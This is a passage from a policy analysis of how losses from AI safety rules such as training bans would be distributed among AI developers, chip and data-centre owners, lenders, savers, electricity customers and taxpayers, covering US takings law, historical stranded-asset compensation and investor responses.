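A change-in-law clause may let a supplier pass on the extra costs of new rules, or let either side renegotiate or leave. The only ground for exit that Reuters reported in the Microsoft agreement is a serious breach by Microsoft, so a training ban would not by itself release Anthropic. American courts sometimes excuse a party when an unexpected event destroys the main purpose of a contract, but Anthropic would struggle to argue that a safety rule was unexpected, since it has proposed one itself.

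A halt to construction would usually hurt the data-centre owner instead. Leases often let a tenant cancel if the building is not ready by an agreed date. In the earlier example of the half-finished campus, a one-year delay in rent cost $0.24 billion. If the tenant could leave after a six-month delay, the owner might lose all the rent and be left with an empty building in a remote place. A force majeure clause could help the owner if it extended the deadline when a government stopped the work.

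Residual-value guarantees can move the loss to a chip maker. The guarantor promises that equipment will be worth at least a set amount on a set date, and pays any shortfall. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes roughly $36 billion of chip-lease debt from the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, with Broadcom supporting the chips' value for the senior lenders, who are repaid first. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the debt at about $35 billion and Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion, leaving about $6 billion unguaranteed. Broadcom would therefore share the lenders' losses on chips it had already sold.

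Broadcom is also becoming a lender. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic can pay chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. Interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic issued all the notes at once and repaid them after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. By saving cash, the notes would help Anthropic get through a short pause, but Broadcom would lose more if Anthropic failed.

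Anthropic could also lose other sources of money when it needed them most. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a rule that reduced Anthropic's sales might also reduce that funding. Amazon will lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, and a halt to construction could delay those milestones.

### Dividing one loss between owner and lender

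The earlier example of chips bought for $10 billion shows how debt divides a loss. The chips were worth $10.1 billion when the rule took effect, a year after purchase. Suppose the owner still owed $7 billion at that point, and the lender could claim the chips but none of the owner's other property. The owner's stake was then worth $3.1 billion, which is the most the owner could lose:

owner's loss = the smaller of (total loss) and (value before the rule − debt)

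lender's loss = total loss − owner's loss

| What happens to the chips | Total loss | Owner's loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glut of computing cuts earnings by 40 percent | $4.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Half the capacity stands idle for good | $5.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Half the capacity stands idle for one year | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | zero |

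(Rounding explains why some rows don't add up exactly.)

If the owner had owed only $4 billion, the lender would have lost nothing in any of these cases. Smaller loans and guarantees both protect lenders by shifting losses to others, but neither reduces the total loss. If a chip maker had guaranteed that the chips would be worth $6 billion, and half the capacity stood idle permanently, the chip maker would pay $0.9 billion and the lender's loss would fall from $1.9 billion to $1 billion.

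The last row of the table assumes that the owner can keep up the loan payments. Repaying $7 billion in four equal yearly instalments at 10 percent interest takes $2.2 billion a year. With half their capacity idle, the chips earn $1.6 billion that year, so the owner must find $0.6 billion elsewhere. Covering that shortfall is worthwhile because the owner's stake is still worth $1.7 billion. A hyperscaler could pay easily, but an indebted neocloud might not find the money and could lose chips that are worth more than the loan. If the lender then had to sell them quickly during a pause, it might lose money too. The lender could avoid both losses by agreeing to wait a year for payment.

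### Cloud companies, builders and their backers

Amazon could absorb the loss of Anthropic as a customer. The $110 billion agreement averages $11 billion a year, which is small compared with the $220 billion of capital spending Amazon plans for 2026, and Amazon would still own the chips. But Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, Mint reports, and it recorded a $50.5 billion gain on its Anthropic stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A rule that weakened Anthropic could reduce the value of both the contract and the shares.

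Bankers use the term "wrong-way risk" for cases where a company has the most at stake with a customer just when that customer is least able to pay. This risk has become common among AI suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC took part in the $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it, so they might offset some of their losses by gaining customers if a rule held back Anthropic alone.

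Neoclouds have fewer other businesses to fall back on. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave, which has heavy debts, also has an agreement with Anthropic. If a large customer stopped paying, these companies would face the same problem as the indebted owner in the chip example.

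Oracle is larger, but it could lose revenue and still have costs to cover. Much of the value of its $664 billion of contracted future revenue depends on AI developers being able to pay. Wisconsin's demand for about $7 billion in collateral also means that Oracle could owe money for power equipment even after a tenant had stopped paying rent. Oracle can limit its losses if its customers have promised to cover those costs, or if it can find new customers.

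SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI and also backs SB Energy, a data centre builder that expects most of its $430 billion in contracts to come from OpenAI. If a rule made OpenAI cut its plans, SoftBank would lose money on both investments. SB Energy has yet to complete a data centre, so its loss would be far smaller than $430 billion, but it would include the cost of cancelling orders.

Private credit funds are exposed indirectly, through loans that finance data centers and chips. The venture that owns Meta's Hyperion campus, for example, borrowed $27 billion, and Apollo and Blackstone arranged the chip-lease debt that Broadcom supports. Pension funds and insurers provide much of the money for such loans. Because private loans rarely trade, investors may learn of a loss months later than they would if they held listed shares.

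### Savers, electricity customers and taxpayers

Anthropic's listing made its shares much easier for ordinary savers to buy. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual investors. That could be as much as $16 billion of the $81.3 billion that the main offering raised. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) says that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, is likely to add Anthropic to its global standard indexes. Funds that copy those indexes would then have to buy the shares, so people who invest in the funds would own part of Anthropic without choosing to.

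A broad index fund would have only a small share of its money in Anthropic, but some savers are far more exposed. Cape Fear Advisors describes a closed-end fund that has $134 million, about 18 percent of its assets, tied to the company. If Anthropic's value halved, the fund would lose about 9 percent. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company and would lose far more money than any saver, but most of it would be gains they had never cashed in. A saver who paid $83 a share for the fund would lose savings. The fund's shares fell as low as $73.85 within a week of listing, although no new rule had been introduced.

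Electricity customers can lose money even if they own no shares. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines and a substation for a data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 20 years. If a training ban closes the site after five years, $375 million remains unpaid. Divided among a million households, that is $375 each, before interest. Collateral of the kind Wisconsin demanded would make the data-centre company pay instead. The loss would be smaller if another business needed the power.

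In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate electricity grid, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic promised in February to pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. But Anthropic was still working out what to do about capacity leased in existing data centres, so the promise is least clear for sites where another company deals with the utility.

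Taxpayers share the loss even if the government rescues nobody. American companies can generally deduct business losses from taxable profits, and the federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent. If the owner in the chip example deducted the whole $3.1 billion loss from other profits, it would pay about $0.65 billion less tax. A neocloud with no profits couldn't use the deduction until it made some, which might never happen. Towns that expected property tax from a new data centre would also collect less.

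### When losses spread to other borrowers

The same loss does more damage to the wider economy when it falls on lenders. Suppose a bank has made $100 billion of loans and has $10 billion of its own capital, which absorbs losses. If it loses $2 billion on loans for data centres, it has $98 billion of loans and $8 billion of capital. To bring capital back to a tenth of its loans without raising new money, it must cut its lending to $80 billion. Businesses that have nothing to do with AI then find it harder to borrow. If the bank's shareholders put in another $1.8 billion, it could keep the remaining $98 billion of loans.

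When borrowers default, losses can spread to the banks that lent to them. Mercure and colleagues left this contagion out of their estimate for fossil fuels. A fall in share prices is less likely to cause it, because shareholders who bought with savings have no loan to default on. The $2–3 trillion that American shares lost on 5 November 2026 is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Better measures are how much banks had lent against chips and data centres, and how much value those assets could lose before the banks lost anything.

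The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that growing links between AI companies and credit markets could make a fall in AI share prices more dangerous. The "shadow borrowing" that the Bank for International Settlements described adds to the danger. Each lender may think its loan is safe because a rich company is paying the rent, without knowing how many other commitments that company has made.

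Both institutions were concerned about a general fall in AI investment. A safety rule could cause similar losses, but it could affect every developer on the same day, so lenders would be less protected by spreading their loans among several companies. However, regulators would know the date in advance and could ask banks to raise capital or renegotiate loans before the rule took effect.

### Finding the final owners

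A company's loss ultimately falls on the people who own it or have lent to it. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues, 2022) traces losses from oil and gas production sites through chains of shareholding to the final owners. No equivalent study seems to exist for AI.

The basic calculation multiplies the fall in a developer's value by the ownership share at each link between the developer and the investor. If Amazon owned 12 percent of Anthropic, the most its agreement allows, and a pension fund owned 1 percent of Amazon, a $100 billion fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $12 billion and the pension fund $0.12 billion. If the fund also owned 1 percent of Anthropic directly, it would lose another $1 billion. The fund's $0.12 billion is part of Amazon's $12 billion, so a researcher adding up the losses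 would count it only once.

Shareholdings alone would misidentify who bears the loss, because many AI chips belong to one company while another must pay for them. If a rule leaves Amazon's chips idle while Anthropic keeps paying, Anthropic's shareholders bear the loss, and Amazon's lose only through Amazon's stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic fails, Amazon's shareholders lose the remaining payments, minus whatever Amazon can earn from the chips elsewhere. A study would therefore have to use the contracts to assign losses to companies before tracing them to shareholders, and would need separate results for developers that survive and developers that fail.

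Anthropic's filing has enough detail to try tracing the loss to its largest suppliers. Listed funds publish their holdings, so a researcher could also trace part of the loss to savers. Private credit would be the hardest to trace, since outsiders often cannot see who has invested in a fund or what guarantees its borrowers have given.

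## Whether governments must or should compensate the losers

American law usually lets a government restrict how people use their property without paying them, even if they lose a lot of money. It must pay when it takes the property itself. Most AI safety rules would restrict use, so most developers and investors would probably have no legal right to compensation. A government might still pay them because it thinks this is fair or because it wants them to stop fighting the rule.

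### When a rule counts as a taking

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Until 1922 the Supreme Court applied it only to seizures and physical invasions, such as a government dam flooding someone's land. That year the court ruled that a regulation could also be a taking if it went "too far".

The usual test for "too far" comes from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* lists the three factors courts weigh: how much the rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. On the last factor, FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings*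 explains that courts find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when a public programme redistributes economic benefits and burdens.

Courts have no formula for combining the factors. The station's owner lost because it could still earn an adequate return from the existing building and might have got permission for a smaller addition. The court also refused to treat the air above the station as a separate property that the city had taken in full. A chip owner would face the same difficulty if it claimed that a cap had taken its "right to train" while the chips could still run finished models.

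Landowners have a stronger claim to compensation. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in 1986, and two years later South Carolina banned building on them. A trial judge found that the ban had made the lots worthless and awarded Lucas more than $1.2 million. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government must generally pay when a rule leaves land with no economically valuable use, even if the legislature passed the rule to prevent harm.

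The government owes nothing, however, if property or nuisance law already forbade the use. The court gave the example of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The state could order its removal without paying, even if that destroyed the site's only productive use.

*Lucas* is also little help to owners of movable property such as chips. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that these owners ought to know a new regulation might make their goods worthless. It cited a 1979 case in which a ban stopped traders from selling eagle feathers they had legally acquired before it took effect. The traders got no compensation, partly because they could still keep the feathers or charge people to see them. The same reasoning would probably apply to Nvidia's unsold H20 chips, since the export rule left Nvidia owning them.

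In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government must pay for movable property it takes, just as it must for a house. The case concerned a programme meant to stabilise raisin prices by making growers hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The court also rejected the argument that growers had agreed to give up raisins in return for permission to sell the rest.

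Whether the government takes property or only limits its use matters more than the size of the loss. Hodges and La Fetra (2025), in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, quote a 2021 Supreme Court decision in which the Court asked whether the government had taken property "for itself or someone else" or had restricted the owner's ability to use it.

### A training cap, a halted data centre and a handover of chips

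The owner of the chips would probably lose a claim for compensation over a training cap. In the earlier example, a glut after a training ban cut the value of year-old chips from $10.1 billion to about $6 billion. Courts have refused compensation for proportionally much larger losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, by the owner's account, cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. A closer parallel is a Pennsylvania rule that made mining companies leave half the coal under certain buildings in the ground. The Court found no taking in 1987, because the rule served a broad public purpose and the companies could still mine at a profit.

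The owner's expectations would depend on when it bought the chips. Congress had passed no limit on training by the end of 2026, so a company that bought chips in 2023 could say it had no reason to expect one. A company that bought them after AI executives had publicly asked for a slowdown would have a weaker case. A cap on every developer would also count against the owner, because it would look like ordinary regulation.

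Marien (2025), in *TakeTok*, similarly argues that the government would not owe compensation for banning a foreign web service, and that the *Penn Central* test applies to such a ban. The 2025 paper concerns the law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a ban. If Marien is right, the government probably wouldn't have to compensate a developer for blocking a model's release either, although courts have decided few comparable cases.

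Developers and shareholders would have even weaker claims than chip owners. A developer that must pay for chips it can no longer use for training has lost the benefit of a contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a company whose steel contract became useless when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Congressional Research Service also describes a 1984 case in which a landowner could not recover the fall in market value that followed the government's first legal step towards buying the land. A shareholder who lost money because Congress was debating a bill would likewise have difficulty recovering the loss.

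A builder whose site the government shuts down could try to use *Lucas*, because the site is land. But it would have to show that the land had no valuable use left, and a site with a grid connection usually has some. Temporary halts are even harder to challenge. In a 2002 case about a ban on building around Lake Tahoe from 1981 to 1984, the Supreme Court held that courts must look at the property's whole life, not just the years of the ban. The earlier one-year halt at an $8.2 billion campus cost the owner about $1.5 billion, or 18 percent. The builder's best argument under *Penn Central* would be that it spent the money after the government gave it a permit.

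If the government ordered companies to hand over their chips, it would almost certainly have to pay. Under *Horne*, the payment is normally the property's market value when the government takes it. If a company's chips were worth $10.1 billion and the government took half, it would owe about $5 billion. If a training ban had already lowered the chips' value, that half would be worth about $3 billion. To seek the higher amount, the owner could argue that the ban and the handover were parts of one project, since American courts generally ignore price changes caused by the government's own plan to acquire the property.

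MIRI's draft treaty, which would gather chips at supervised sites, falls between regulation and seizure. If owners kept control of their chips and only had to admit inspectors, a court would probably treat the arrangement as regulation. If officials decided who could use the chips, it would look more like *Horne*. Even a small permanent intrusion can be a taking. In 1982 the Supreme Court made New York compensate landlords who had to accept cable-television equipment that took up at most 1.5 cubic feet. A government-owned monitoring device in every server rack might raise the same problem, although the compensation for a few inches of space would be tiny.

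Forcing companies to hand over shares would also resemble *Horne*. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that large AI companies give up half their stock. Ilya Somin, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called this an obvious case of confiscation and argued that taking only half would not change that. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem. It also doubts that a company could freely agree to give shares to a government that controls its contracts and permits.

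Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, argues that the government owes compensation when it uses property as a building block in a public project. Under this theory, it would clearly owe compensation for chips it seized for a government computing centre, but not for chips that a safety rule left idle.

Model weights raise a separate difficulty because their value depends on secrecy. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for weights, and that the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in 1984. In that case, which concerned pesticide data submitted to a federal agency, the Court found a taking only for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. A licensing law could therefore reduce the risk of claims by not promising to keep companies' information secret, though some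 scholars think the government can't make companies give up their right to secrecy in exchange for a licence.

Courts are also more likely to strike down a disclosure rule if companies have no way to claim payment. A federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their products' ingredients, partly for this reason. Musser therefore recommends setting up a process for compensation claims in advance, such as arbitration. The government might also rely on exceptions for emergencies and public health, but no court has settled whether these cover AI.

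### What a foreign backer could claim

Foreign investors sometimes have another way to seek compensation. Many countries have signed treaties that let an investor from one country bring a claim against the other's government before a panel of arbitrators. The investor might argue that a rule amounts to expropriation, or that the government broke a specific promise the investor had relied on. The panel can order the government to pay but normally can't cancel the rule.

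An investor's nationality determines whether it can bring a treaty claim against the United States. The United States has no treaty allowing such claims by Japanese or British investors, so SoftBank could not bring one directly over its stake in OpenAI. An investor from Singapore could, under that country's trade agreement with the United States. It might claim its share of the fall in a developer's value, but the American government would reply that a small shareholder can't claim for a loss suffered by the company as a whole.

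SoftBank could try to gain treaty protection by holding its stake through a Singaporean subsidiary, but treaties often exclude shell companies, and arbitration panels object when an investor moves its assets after seeing a dispute coming. In 2015 a panel rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim against Australia's plain-packaging law because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong firm after the law became foreseeable.

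Recent American treaties also state that general rules protecting public safety rarely count as expropriation. Many let a government take whatever measures it considers necessary for national security. A claim would have a better chance if a rule singled out foreign owners or broke a written promise. American companies could face fewer obstacles to claims abroad, where some older treaties contain neither of these protections for governments.

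Treaty claims can still affect the outcome of a dispute. When Germany decided to close its nuclear plants, the Swedish company Vattenfall sought about €4.7 billion under an energy treaty, while German companies had to rely on German courts.

### Who paid for stranded power plants

Germany's nuclear case shows how a court can compensate owners for relying on a government's promise without giving them all the profit they expected. In late 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it cancelled the extension and set closing dates, the last in 2022. The Constitutional Court upheld the closures in 2016, but ruled that the companies deserved some compensation for money they had spent because of the extension and for electricity output that an earlier law had guaranteed them.

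In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay four energy companies €2.43 billion in public money over its accelerated nuclear phase-out, and the companies dropped their claims. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. An AI developer would have a comparable argument if a government promised that it could train models until 2030, then banned training in 2028 after the developer had bought the chips, but not if the developer had merely hoped to avoid regulation.

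American electricity customers paid for stranded power plants in the 1990s. Utilities had built expensive plants with regulators' approval, expecting to recover the cost from customers who had no other supplier. When states began to allow competition, customers could leave for cheaper power. In 1995 the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that utilities could lose $135 billion.

Federal and state regulators let utilities recover much of this money, often through a charge that customers had to pay even if they changed supplier. California, where the estimated cost was about $28 billion, froze electricity rates. Utilities there used the difference between the frozen rates and their lower costs to pay off the old investments. In 2000 wholesale prices rose above the frozen rates, and the utilities began losing money on every sale. The state's largest utility filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Elsewhere,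 some utilities sold supposedly stranded plants for more than their recorded value. Regulators who set compensation in advance can therefore badly misjudge the loss.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, is the closest parallel to a finished AI model that a regulator bars from release. The Long Island Lighting Company spent nearly $6 billion building it. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, federal regulators required evacuation plans for nuclear plants, and the local county decided that residents could not evacuate safely. The plant ran only low-power tests and never supplied electricity commercially. In 1989 the company agreed to sell it to a state authority for $1 and close it in return for permission to raise electricity rates, so customers bore most of the cost.

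Regulators can also leave the loss with shareholders. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1989 Supreme Court case, *Duquesne Light*, in which a state refused to let a utility charge its customers for cancelled nuclear plants. The Court found no taking because the refusal had only a small effect on the company overall.

These utilities differed from AI companies because regulators had approved their investments and limited their prices. A utility that can't earn unusually high profits in good years has a stronger claim to protection in bad ones than Anthropic, whose shareholders accepted no such limit. AI companies also can't recover much of their losses by raising prices if customers are free to switch, so a government that wanted users to pay would need a levy on the whole industry.

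### How guaranteed compensation encourages overbuilding

The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that promising compensation can encourage people to invest too much. Suppose a company is considering a $1 billion training site that would be worth $1.3 billion, but there is a 30 percent chance of a rule that would make it worthless. The site is worth 0.7 × $1.3 billion, or $0.91 billion, on average, so building it wastes an average of $0.09 billion.

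Without compensation, the company would not build. If the government promised to repay the $1 billion if a rule arrived, the company would expect to receive $0.91 billion + 0.3 × $1 billion, or $1.21 billion, and would build. Its expected profit would be $0.21 billion, less than the $0.3 billion taxpayers would expect to pay.

Compensation gives companies an incentive to invest more when the payment rises with the amount invested. A fixed payment, based for example on the chips each company owned before anyone proposed the rule, would not reward companies for buying more. It would still cost taxpayers money, and companies might build early if they expected governments to use the same method again.

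In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that investors should bear the risk of legal change as they bear market risk. Nobody compensates the owner of an old chip when Nvidia releases a better one, so the owner has reason to plan for that. If investors also have to plan for safety rules, they will favour chips with other uses and contracts they can leave. Shareholders can spread the remaining risk by owning many companies. Kaplow's argument also applies to gains. A halt to construction might enrich the owners of finished data centres, and few people suggest making them hand over the increase. If the government compensated only the losers, taxpayers would partly be paying for transfers between companies.

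The comparison with markets is imperfect because the government decides whether the loss happens. Making it compensate owners could discourage officials from imposing costs carelessly, but it could also discourage them from adopting good rules. Suppose a rule costs owners $4 billion and prevents accidents that would cost the public $6 billion on average. The rule is worth adopting, but a department that had to pay the $4 billion from its own budget might reject it because preventing accidents would bring in no money. Compensation would improve the decision only if officials also gave proper weight to the accidents prevented.

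Investors may also avoid useful projects if they fear that a government will encourage them to build something and then make it worthless. This risk matters most when the government wants them to invest, for example in secure facilities for testing dangerous models. A clear promise about those facilities would address the concern without protecting every data centre.

### Fairness, and buying consent

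Fairness arguments for compensation are strongest for people who relied on official encouragement and could not easily protect themselves. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) reports that about forty American states offer subsidies for data centres, and that a presidential order encourages federal agencies to support them with loans, grants and tax incentives. A local builder that accepted such an offer has a better case than a developer that has warned for years that its own products might need strict rules. Any compensation should subtract the subsidies the builder has already received, because otherwise taxpayers would pay twice for part of the same building.

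Compensation should go to whoever lost the money, who may not own the property. Paying Amazon for idle chips that Anthropic was still renting, for example, would compensate a company that had lost nothing. But paying Anthropic would reward it for signing a contract it couldn't leave. If developers expected such payments, they would have less reason to bargain for exit rights.

Payments can also persuade opponents to accept a rule, as the higher rates did at Shoreham. If a one-year delay would cost the public $6 billion in accidents, spending $2 billion to avoid it would be worthwhile even if the recipients didn't deserve the money. But companies may learn to resist until someone pays them. A single offer that shrinks each month would give them less reason to wait.

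### Buying data centres and chips

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that governments buy stranded data centres and turn them into a public cloud, computing capacity that a public body runs for researchers and other users. He imagines a market crash in which neoclouds and data-centre ventures go bankrupt and courts auction their property. Federal research laboratories and state computing centres could then buy it at very low prices, though he warns them not to bid the prices up.

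Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, their suppliers or the financial firms exposed to them. If the government does help a company financially, he wants the public to receive something comparable in return, such as shares. Some in the industry may expect more generous treatment. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI's finance chief suggested in 2025 that the government might guarantee financing for chips and data centres, though the company backed away from the remark. J.P. Morgan analysts added up how much AI investment private markets could supply and labelled the remaining $1.4 trillion a need for "Alternative Capital/Government".

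Buying stranded assets after a safety rule would differ from buying them after a crash, because the government itself would have caused the fall in price. A government that could restrict chips and then buy them cheaply would have a financial reason to make the rule too strict. Owners would complain that it had avoided the Takings Clause by lowering the price before it bought. An independent body could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the price. The public cloud would also have to obey the rule, since dangerous training is no safer in a public laboratory.

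Ramzanali also cites a milder proposal by Pranav Nathan and Melanie Hsieh, under which companies would lease spare computing capacity to government systems. Leasing would suit a short pause, because the companies could take their chips back afterwards. A full buyout would be better suited to a permanent limit on training, but there seems to be no detailed proposal for one.

The government's cost would depend on what it paid for the chips and what it did with them. If it paid the full $10.1 billion for the chips in the earlier example and rented them out for inference, it would own chips worth about $6 billion and lose about $4 billion. If it destroyed them, it would lose the whole $10.1 billion, but the glut would shrink and other chip owners would earn more, so the government might reasonably charge those owners part of the cost.

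A government could use an auction to find out how little owners would accept for their chips. Each owner would name a price, and the government would accept the lowest offers until it reached its target. Germany has used auctions of this kind to close coal power plants. The government would have to compare prices per unit of computing power. If it compared prices per chip, it would mostly buy old chips that their owners were about to replace, and the newest training clusters would keep running.

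## How the prospect of loss changes what developers and investors do

Most developers and investors could not count on compensation, so they have reason to protect themselves before a rule takes effect. They might buy fewer chips, which would slow AI development, or rush to finish a model before the deadline, which could make the model more dangerous. They can also lobby against the rule, as the next section explains. Evidence from AI companies supports some of these responses, but others are still conjecture.

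### Buying fewer chips

A policy hazard is the yearly probability that a government adopts a value-destroying rule. It acts like a higher discount rate, because a payment due several years from now arrives only if no rule has ended it by then. If the hazard is h and the discount rate is r, a payment C due in t years is worth:

value today = C × (1 − h)^t ÷ (1 + r)^t

The chips in the earlier examples cost $10 billion and would earn $3.2 billion a year for five years, which is worth $12.1 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that a government will prohibit their use entirely, the company has only a 59 percent chance of receiving the fifth year's earnings. All five years' earnings are then worth $9.1 billion, less than the chips cost, so the company doesn't buy them. Raising the discount rate to 22 percent would have the same effect.

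A milder rule deters much less investment. If the rule would only cause a glut that cut the chips' earnings by 40 percent, they would be worth $10.9 billion and the company would still buy them. Even a total prohibition would make the purchase not worthwhile only if the chance of it being imposed reached about 7 percent a year.

The same hazard reduces the value of longer-lived assets more. It cuts the value of the chips by a quarter, but it would halve the value of a building that would otherwise earn a steady rent for 25 years, if the rule also ended the rent. Investors who feared a ban might therefore keep buying chips for existing data centres while refusing to fund new data centres.

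A company may also wait even when buying now looks profitable. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains that a buyer who makes an investment that can't easily be reversed gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and that this chance is worth money.

Suppose Congress will vote within a year on a ban that would make the chips worthless from the second year on. The ban has a 20 percent chance of passing, and if it fails it won't come back. A company that buys the chips now has an expected profit of about $0.3 billion. If it waits for the vote, it avoids the loss if the ban passes, and otherwise pays $10 billion for chips worth $12.1 billion. The expected profit from waiting is worth about $1.5 billion today (0.8 × $2.13 billion ÷ 1.1), so the company should wait.

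But that assumes the opportunity will be just as good next year. If waiting would lose the company customers to a rival, and this cut the chips' earnings by more than about 14 percent, it should buy now. Waiting is therefore probably worth less to a frontier developer than to the owner of a remote building with no immediate competitor.

The chief investment officers of the investment firm Bridgewater warned clients in July 2026 that regulation could destabilise AI capital spending by reducing the return on capital, or simply by making long-term investment more uncertain, according to CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn*. They doubted that higher interest rates or falling share prices would reduce companies' desire to spend, but noted that the expansion now depends on outside investors' willingness to finance it.

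Between January and the autumn, the four largest spenders raised their spending plans for 2026, even as calls for regulation grew. Fear of regulation may have limited the increase, but it clearly did not outweigh the demand for computing.

### Whether investors already charge for the risk

Investors usually pay less for shares exposed to a risk they can't avoid by diversifying. Buyers then earn a higher return on average, and the companies raise less money for each share they sell. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) looks for this kind of extra return among companies exposed to AI.

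Shen built a list of AI terms from the titles of 159,444 academic papers and measured how often the terms came up when companies' managers spoke to financial analysts. The study sorted companies into ten groups by this measure and compared the returns of the most and least exposed. With large companies given more weight, the most exposed group earned 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points a month more from 2009 to 2024 than standard models of share returns could explain, or roughly 8 to 12 points a year. When every company counted equally, the more exposed ones earned less.

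Shen argues that the difference arises because regulation mostly threatens large companies already established in AI, while investors value smaller ones for their opportunities. In the ten days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the companies most exposed to AI returned 1.84 percentage points less than the least exposed, after adjusting for the market. The gap shrank when Shen left out large companies, as expected if regulation mostly threatens them.

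The premium could have other causes. Managers who talk about AI may be describing a successful product, and large AI companies may have earned high returns because the technology did better than investors expected. Shen also estimated expected returns from option prices, which don't depend on the returns investors later earned, and found a smaller premium of 0.45 to 0.73 points a month. Another method, designed to correct for factors left out of the study, gave mostly insignificant results. The market's reaction to Biden's order is better evidence about regulation, but it comes from a single event.

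Adding 8 percentage points to the discount rate would reduce the value of the chips in the example to $10 billion, which is what they cost. Shen's premium shouldn't all be attributed to safety rules, though, because the study covers AI regulation in general and many kinds of company.

Lower investment probably reduces risk if it slows the training of dangerous models. But it could increase risk if companies cut security and testing in response, or if the most cautious investors left and the others kept funding development.

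### Hurrying to finish before the rule

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named the possibility that announcing a climate policy raises emissions at first the "green paradox". Suppose the owner of an oil field can earn $60 from a barrel today or $66 next year. At 10 percent interest, the two are worth the same. A 20 percent chance of a ban by next year lowers the average earnings from waiting to $52.80, worth $48 today, so the owner pumps now. Mercure and colleagues simulated this behaviour in their "sell-out" scenarios for fossil fuels.

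The argument needs some adjustment for AI. Oil left in the ground can be extracted later, but unused chip time cannot be saved, so a developer has no stock of computation to use up early. It can, however, move a training run or a product launch forward. Whether that is profitable depends largely on grandfathering, meaning whether the rules exempt models already trained or released.

Suppose a model needs eight more months of work, and a rule taking effect in six months will ban new models but exempt those already on sale. The model will earn $4 billion if the developer meets the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Renting more chips for $0.5 billion would save one month, and skipping a month of safety tests would save a second. Doing both would earn the developer $3.5 billion after paying for the chips, so rushing would be worthwhile unless it expected to lose more than that by skipping the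 tests. The exemption might also increase the $4 billion, because no competitor could release a better model later. If the rule also banned existing models, rushing would bring in at most a few months of sales.

Developers might rush out a model to beat a safety rule, but this is conjecture because there seems to be no documented case. Such a rush would also be hard to recognise, because developers already hurry to beat each other. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* attributes Anthropic's huge compute commitments to each new model needing more computing power than the last, which is a simpler explanation than stocking up before a rule.

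If developers rushed to finish models before the rule took effect, risk would almost certainly increase in the short run. They would finish more models in less time, and the rule would then exempt the least tested ones.

### Taking bigger risks near insolvency

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. This can make a reckless plan attractive to the owners of a company that is about to fail.

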